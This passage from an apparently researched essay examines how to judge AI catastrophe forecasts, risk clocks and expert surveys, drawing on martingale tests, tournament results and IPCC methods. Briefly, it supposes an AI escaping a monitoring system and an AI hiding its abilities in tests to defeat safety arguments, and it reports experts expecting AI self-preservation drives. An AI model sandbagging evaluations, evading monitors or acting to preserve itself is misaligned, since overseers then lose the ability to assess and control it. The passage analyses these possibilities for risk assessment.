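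In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have been better judges overall, or their own views may have been closer to the middle of the group, which could have made the middle easier to guess. Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 proposal that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They recommend asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside each long-run question, and treating the result as a second-best measure until researchers know how well it predicts real outcomes over longer periods.

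### How much a probability should move

Another test needs only a record of one panel's answers over time. The question must concern a fixed event with a fixed deadline, for example "Will an AI-caused disaster kill more than a million people before 2050?" Suppose the panel's probability is p this year and q next year. If the panel expects q to be higher or lower than p, it should change its answer now. So the average of q, over everything the panel might learn in the meantime, has to equal p. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

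Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out what this implies about the size of the moves. They measure movement by the squared change, (q − p)². They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Write E for an average over what the panel might learn, so that E[q] = p. Then:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

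expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal, and the same holds in every later year, so we can add the years up. At the deadline everyone knows the answer, so the uncertainty is zero. The expected total movement from now until then is therefore p(1 − p), regardless of what the panel learns or when.

Two tosses of a fair coin show that this works. The four possible results are equally likely, so the chance of two heads starts at 25%.

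| Tosses | Chance of two heads over time | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

The average is 0.25 × 0.75, as it should be.

An AI panel that starts at 5% has an allowance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for squared movement. Suppose it is alarmed one year and calmer the next, so its estimate alternates between 5% and 10%. Each change adds 0.05² = 0.0025, so the panel reaches its allowance after 19 changes. Its estimate is then 10%, and its uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, higher than the 0.0475 it started with.

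The allowance is only an average, so a sensible panel could exceed it by bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster will reach 20 times the allowance at most 5% of the time. For this panel, that threshold is a total movement of 0.95, or 380 swings. A panel that reports once a year would need nearly four centuries to fail this test on one question.

The test becomes practical with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, a total movement of at least 3. Twelve questions that start at 50% and run to their deadlines should produce that much, as should 64 that start at 5%. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much on one event tended to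 do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Prices on a large betting exchange moved by about the right amount.

A panel's risk estimate can move too much if its members overreact to news or forget what was already known, and too little if they cling to an opinion. Random error always adds movement, so if a panel replaces several members each year, its estimate might move too much even though everyone on it reasons well.

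A related test uses only the direction of the moves. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of language models, compares each change in a probability with the probability before it. The two should be unrelated, because a forecaster's current estimate of 10% shouldn't tell us which way they will move next. The swinging panel fails badly, since it always goes down from 10% and up from 5%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents. A positive relationship suggests that the agent is reinforcing its existing belief, and a negative one suggests that it is overreacting.

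Neither test can detect when a panel's steady estimates are wrong. A panel that said 5% every year would pass until the deadline even if the right answer were 50%. The tests can detect a panel whose estimates swing with the headlines, as people suspect the clocks' settings do.

### Hands that only move forward

The Doomsday Clock has moved eight times since 2010, always towards midnight. IMD's clock also moved only forward through March 2026. If each move had an equal chance of going either way, the chance of eight in a row towards midnight would be 1 in 256. A critic could reasonably ask why the Bulletin's board doesn't use its record to anticipate the next few moves and make them now.

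This objection works only if the settings are probabilities of one fixed event, and they aren't. The board could mean something like the danger in the coming year. A catastrophe in the coming year is a different event each January, and its probability can keep rising as long as the world gets more dangerous. An actuary similarly gives a 70-year-old a higher chance of dying within the year at every birthday, without being biased. IMD's clock is supposed to show how near a technology is to a tipping point, so it will move forward if the technology keeps improving.

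A panel's estimate for a fixed event can rationally move in the same direction for many years. Suppose a panel sees a 5% chance of catastrophe before some deadline, and a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as a treaty that everyone obeys, that would eliminate the danger. Each year without a breakthrough is then slightly bad news, so the panel should raise its probability by dividing it by 0.9.

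| Years without a breakthrough | Chance of getting this far without one | Panel's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 81% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 66% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 53% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 43% | 11.6% |

Eight forward moves in a row have a 43% chance here, not 1 in 256. The small rises balance the rare fall to zero, since 43% of 11.6% is 5%. The movement test would not show a problem either, because the squares of the small steps add up to only about 0.0006. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day he avoids one, and a careless analyst could mistake this pattern for bias.

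The Clock's history fits this pattern fairly well. Its eight moves away from midnight averaged nearly four minutes, while its 19 moves towards midnight averaged less than two. The eight moves since 2010, all towards midnight, add up to 4 minutes and 35 seconds, so a single move back like the seven-minute one in 1991 would more than cancel them. But the board has never said what would make it move the hand back that far or how likely it thinks this is, so outsiders can't tell whether it is waiting for good news or moving the hand forward out of habit.

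IMD came close to saying which way it expects its clock to move. It ended its March 2026 announcement by wondering whether the clock "stabilizes or moves closer to midnight", and didn't mention a move away from midnight, although it says elsewhere that regulation could cause one. If the settings were probabilities of a fixed event, this would be a mistake, because a team that expects the clock either to stay put or to move forward should already have moved it forward.

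Nobody can run the movement test on the clocks as they stand, and converting the seconds to another unit wouldn't help. The test works because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so we can judge how large a move is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without a known scale, any sequence of moves could be normal. A number that jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times would be very strange for a probability, but it could be routine for an estimate of a quantity that might turn out to be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The Clock has no known scale, so four seconds may be a large move or a tiny one.

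### When the argument behind a tiny probability is wrong

All these checks have trouble with very small probabilities. An expert who says that the chance of disaster is one in a billion can't have learned this by counting disasters. The number comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the expert has really given the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The chance we want is:

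P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert's argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. The true risk is therefore about 1,000 times the expert's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

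The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Mistakes can be in the calculation, the model or the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The bound on cosmic disasters derived from the age of the Earth may also contain a mistake, if the published reply to it is right.

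Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flawed argument can just as easily make a risk look too high as too low. But when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, though it could be much higher.

The problem is therefore most serious for the lowest estimates. Suppose a company argues that its AI system can't escape because a second system monitors everything it does, and puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 100,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of an escape in that case, the corrected figure is about 1 in 9,000, or about 11 times the company's estimate. Suppose a panel instead puts the risk at 5%. If its argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 20%, the corrected figure is 5.15%, which is only slightly higher.

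Waiting for evidence won't settle the company's case, because distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 9,000 would take thousands of years of running such systems. A second, independent argument does help. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. But if both rely on the same test of what the AI system can do, a system that hides its abilities in that test makes both arguments fail.

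## How accurate have experts been about AI?

Researchers regularly ask experts for forecasts about AI, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and something the median AI researcher expected around 2054 happened in 2026. Forecasts of harm are much harder to check because few have reached their deadlines.

### The 2022 tournament

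The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views about humanity's future could persuade one another. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, where they could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could win prizes for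 accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030, but not on questions about 2100. On some questions, they could also win prizes for predicting their peers' answers, as in reciprocal scoring.

The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the institute's figures as reproduced on the Longterm Wiki. Debate had barely narrowed the gap. The two groups also disagreed about pandemics. From their answers, Clancy estimated that the experts saw a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. Both groups had heard the other's case over months of argument, so ignorance of it can't explain much of the disagreement.

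### What the first answers showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, including four about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
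| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. Better language models drove all four results. If we count the results as one surprise and compare each group's average probability, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

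Over all 38 questions, neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but it happened only in AI. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge.

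Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

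Accuracy on these questions had a near-zero correlation with estimates of long-run risk. A weak link is still possible, because with 169 people a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. But the data don't support dismissing the 3% on the grounds that superforecasters are better at forecasting in general.

A narrower argument against the superforecasters' 0.38% is that AI progress surprised them more than it surprised the experts, and people who expect slow progress will probably expect less danger from AI. Some evidence on this should arrive in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

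### A standing panel

In 2025 the institute started something closer to a regular assessment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel that answers new questions every month and is due to run for three years. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

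In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time, nine months after first asking it. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

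The same people answered both times, so new members can't explain the rise, whereas they could explain a change on the Bulletin's board. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. This question is useful for tracking opinion, but it is poorly suited to scoring accuracy because people may still disagree in 2040 about whether AI was the technology of the century.

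Other questions have clear answers, some of which came years earlier than forecast. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table combines his results with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
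|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Median expert: 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

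The median expert expected AI to score 33% on the programming test in 2030. AI reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI also nearly passed the task-length forecast while people were still answering the survey. That forecast started from 1.5 hours on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published the result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

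Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his essay isn't a full scoring of the panel. He also lists some forecasts that held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. By his account, only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

The panel's superforecasters seem to have learned from earlier errors. In 2022, superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than experts did. Those on the panel now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

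### A solved problem that doesn't count yet

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. For 2040 the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

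Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He reports that AI solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. He calls his estimate "woefully off".

Yet a low forecast for 2027 will probably get an excellent score. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 therefore can't qualify before September 2028. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for 2027, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the answer is no, his Brier score on the question will be 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw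 the solution but overlooked the rule and said 90% would get 0.81.

Mayland read the question correctly and gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. But the score for 2027 will depend almost entirely on how well people read the Clay Institute's rules, rather than on how well they understood AI. Even the 2030 question isn't certain to resolve as yes, since the institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of its seven prize problems solved before AI.

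The panel has had trouble with wording elsewhere. An early result gave 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, which readers naturally took for a probability. The question had asked what share of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description. Panelists who were all certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

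### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people but taken much less of each person's time. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, keeping nearly all the questions the same. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, paid those who answered, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%.

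One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined the answers from each round into a single forecast, then found the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The date moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the single year when ChatGPT became widely known. A large revision after such a surprise is reasonable, but anyone who relied on the 2022 date had to redo their plans a year later.

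The question's wording matters even more than the year. Some respondents were asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts reports both dates and openly acknowledges the discrepancy.

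Researchers also get different results depending on whether they fix the year or the probability. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimated how likely an event was by given years, and others estimated when its probability would reach given levels. Each respondent gave three points, and the analysts had to fit a curve to them and then combine everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps depend on judgement. The 2047 figure therefore depends partly on the analysis and may not be a date that any respondent gave.

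A blog post for Rethink Priorities scored forecasts of particular milestones from the oldest round, in 2016. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The scorer had to make some subjective decisions about which milestones AI had reached, and changing two of them raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

The forecasts from the December 2024 round became outdated fastest. More than 1,000 researchers answered, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054. This isn't quite as wrong as it looks, because a 50% chance by 2054 leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance of a solution were the same each year until one was found, the researchers' date would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. That miss alone could be bad luck, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament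 erred in the same direction on all four AI questions, and bad luck is a poor explanation for that pattern.

### A yearly survey with published results

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asks its readers and followers for forecasts each year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the answers of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
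|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
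| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group forecast test scores well. It was nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. It did worse outside the tests, expecting about half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

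For three questions more directly about danger, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, in autonomy, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three ratings went up. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. In the weapons category, many had doubted that AI could give real help to people without expert training.

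A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings in April 2025. If a panel uses a company's own ratings as outcomes, the company controls whether and when the forecasts can be resolved.

Earlier results were also mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions that forecasters had answered on a public forecasting site, over periods from six months to more than six years. They underestimated progress on tests, as the experts in other surveys did, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

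### Who gets asked

AI Digest's forecasters weren't typical. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Despite these views, they mostly didn't exaggerate progress, and those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. But a panel of them would look very alarmed because of their views on extinction.

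Compare the answers of people recruited in different ways:

| Who answered | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Nearly the same question as the researchers' | about 50% |

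The Harvard audience answered before the event began, but they had come to hear about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to that, and also to small changes in the question, the use of ranges for answers, and more than two years of progress in between. Wording and timing alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 50%.

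Critics have made the same complaint about the 5%, suspecting that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

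Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and tended to think the risks were overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted to build it more slowly.

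The clusters were related to people's jobs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel's average could therefore change with its membership, even if no individual changed their mind. With those averages, a panel of eight academics and two safety researchers would score 2.93, which is almost neutral. A panel of two academics and eight safety researchers would score 1.91, a clear rejection of the statement.

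The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and most came through a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. Their exact averages therefore mean little, but the gap is wide.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts more widely. That may be right, but the lack of worry could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom read about it. The most worried were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning.

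This is hard to reconcile with Grace's finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else. The two surveys may have measured different things. Someone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" can conveniently answer 5%, which commits them to much less than agreeing that the risks are overstated. Knowing the vocabulary of safety research may also indicate that someone belongs to a particular school of thought, more than that they have thought hard about the subject.

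Organizers could use seed questions like Cooke's to find out which panel members know current AI well, but not to decide how many safety researchers a panel should have. Whoever appoints a panel, for a clock or a survey, partly determines its answer by choosing the members.

### Forecasts of harm

In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians, which is only a rough method, gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

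That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The study's definition of a catastrophe set a far higher death toll, but it also counted grave damage to things like democracy, which may explain some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in who was asked and how. Both groups of experts answered within the same twelve months, and nobody can yet say which was more accurate.

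Scoring will hardly help to judge how accurate experts are about the largest harms. The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the Brier scores for the two figures would be 0.0000006 and 0.0001, both very close to the perfect score of zero.

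An event that seems to settle a forecast may not meet its exact terms. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

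Experts who have repeatedly predicted AI advances too late should expect the next one sooner than their instincts suggest, and readers can shift published timelines the same way. The record on capabilities gives no similar rule for adjusting estimates of harm. The panel's experts do think the two are connected, since their estimate of the chance of that catastrophe by 2050 rises from 1% to 5% if they assume rapid progress. Anyone who now expects rapid progress could therefore use the higher figure, but no outcome has tested the judgement behind it.

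A more modest forecast, of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026, will be tested first. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of these losses in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

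## Expert ratings in other fields that gained a method or a score

Rachel Bronson believes the Doomsday Clock gets through to the public because its experts set nuance aside. If she is right, a stricter procedure might make their judgement easier to check but the message less effective. Other organisations have faced the same problem. The UN's climate panel has used a coloured diagram of risk since 2001 and has gradually formalised the method behind it. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers on its analysts' forecasts, which let researchers score them. The American government used largely unwritten procedures for its colour-coded terror alert and dropped the alert after nine years.

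### Burning embers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Its "burning embers" diagrams use bars that shade from white through yellow to red as average global temperature rises, with the temperature increase marked on a scale beside them. In the original version, each bar stands for one of five reasons for concern: damage to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the unequal distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large abrupt events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

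The IPCC's procedure was at first a lot like the Bulletin's. The scientists who drew the first diagram, for the 2001 report, met to debate where each colour should begin and decided by consensus. They left out green so that nobody would think any amount of warming was safe. They kept no systematic record of how they reached their judgements, according to *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a history of the diagrams by scientists, some of whom helped make them.

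Only two of the 19 members of the team for the 2007 report had worked on the 2001 chapter. Some people objected that choosing the concerns and placing the colours relied too heavily on expert judgement. Early drafts had a space for an updated diagram, but neither the finished chapter nor the summary for policymakers contained one. The team still published its revised judgements in words, and an academic journal printed the new diagram in 2009.

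| IPCC report | How the authors placed the colours | What changed in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Consensus in meetings, with no systematic record | White, yellow and red |
| 2007 | Consensus of a mostly new team, with written criteria for choosing concerns | No updated diagram until the journal version of 2009 |
| 2014 | Consensus, using 102 "key risks" from other chapters | Purple for very high risk; a confidence level for each change of colour |
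| 2019, on land | Private estimates in two rounds, then discussion | New bars for risks such as unstable food supplies |
| 2019, on oceans | Scores on nine measures | Sea level in place of temperature; separate results for weak and strong protection |

Because the embers use a temperature scale, readers can distinguish a change in expert judgment from a change in the climate. In the 2001 report, the change from moderate to high risk came at 2.85°C of warming, averaged over the bars. In the 2007 assessment it came at 1.5°C. The planet had warmed by far less than 1.35°C in those six years, so the experts must have changed their minds about what a given temperature would do. A clock gives only a single number, so when IMD moved its clock from 20 to 18 minutes to midnight, readers couldn't tell from the change whether IMD thought that AI had become more capable or that the same capabilities were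 more dangerous than it had believed.

Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the change in the embers to new science. In 2001 the experts thought the risk of large abrupt events would become high at about 5.5°C. By 2018 they put it below 2°C, after new evidence about how ice sheets had melted in the past and were melting now. New evidence is a good reason to revise a judgement, but the change of authors in 2007 may also have contributed, and the history doesn't fully separate the causes.

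Changes in definition have also moved the colours. White originally meant little or no effect. In 2014 it came to mean that scientists could not detect any effect and attribute it to climate change, which made the test for turning a bar yellow stricter. Probably partly for this reason, extreme weather looked slightly less risky at low levels of warming than in the previous assessment. Readers can allow for the difference because both definitions are published, but they can't do the same for the Bulletin's decision to start counting climate change in 2007.

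### The protocol of 2019

For its 2019 report on land, the IPCC used a written elicitation protocol that borrowed from Delphi and the Sheffield framework. It worked as follows:

1. The organisers wrote down who could take part and how they would analyse the answers. Eight of the report's authors took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines.
2. The team collected evidence from more than 300 articles in a shared database and agreed on what each level of risk meant. A risk could count as moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares.
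3. For each bar, every expert estimated the temperatures at which the risk would become moderate, high and very high. They gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their reasons.
4. The experts saw everyone's answers plotted together without names, and could revise their own.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of each change of colour until the group agreed.

The bar for food supplies shows why the private rounds are worth recording. Between the first and second rounds, the experts' estimates moved closer together for the starts of moderate and very high risk, but hardly changed for the start of high risk. If the experts had only met and agreed, outsiders would have seen three temperature ranges without learning that one had been harder to settle.

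The last step is still a conversation, because there is no formula for weighing precision against confidence. A narrow range is more useful to governments, but the group can't be as confident in it. It might say with high confidence that high risk begins somewhere between 1.5°C and 2.5°C, or with low confidence that it begins between 1.9°C and 2.1°C. The eight experts had to find a compromise. They also had to discuss and decide what counted as a limit to people's ability to adapt, because the definition of very high risk depends on it.

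The protocol has done less to make different reports comparable. The IPCC's report on oceans, also from 2019, instead scored four kinds of coast on nine measures, such as coastal flooding and the density of buildings and other assets. It subtracted points for protection such as sea walls, and turned totals between 0 and 75 into colours. IMD could publish something similar for its three dimensions of AI risk. But a total of 40 may not mean the same danger for Rotterdam as for an atoll in the Maldives, and Zommers and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate the scores.

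Comparisons between reports therefore depend mainly on the common temperature scale. Zommers and colleagues redrew the old diagrams in the same colours and scale, which makes the changes easy to see. They want future authors to keep the same thresholds from report to report, publish the protocol in advance, and bring in a moderator who is neither an author of the chapter nor one of the experts.

The protocol doesn't seem to have made the diagram harder to understand. The diagram looks much as it did in 2001, and readers can tell that red is worse than yellow without reading the protocol. IPCC findings about the dangers of warming beyond 1.5°C or 2°C also informed the temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Because the agreement came four years before the protocol, this is evidence that the assessments were useful to governments, but not that a formal method made them more useful.

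An AI panel could copy the five steps almost unchanged, but AI has no equivalent of temperature, a single measured quantity that drives most of the harm the IPCC studies. The nearest candidate may be the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already forecasts. But this measure covers one kind of work and depends on which tasks the testers choose. Two AI systems could also handle equally long tasks but pose different risks, because one had far better safeguards or controlled a power grid.

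Even temperature leaves out important things, such as how fast the warming happens and so how long people have to adapt. For some risks, the IPCC has instead used sea level or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Separate scales for different risks might work for AI too. SaferAI's experts did something similar when they estimated the damage from ransomware at five levels of hacking ability, and researchers could turn those estimates into an ember diagram. For an AI system escaping human control, researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

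### Scoring Canadian intelligence forecasts

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes reports on foreign affairs for senior officials in the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division attached numbers to their forecasts, choosing from nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of ten. One analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A forecast described as "almost certain" could be given 9/10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so the officials saw only the words.

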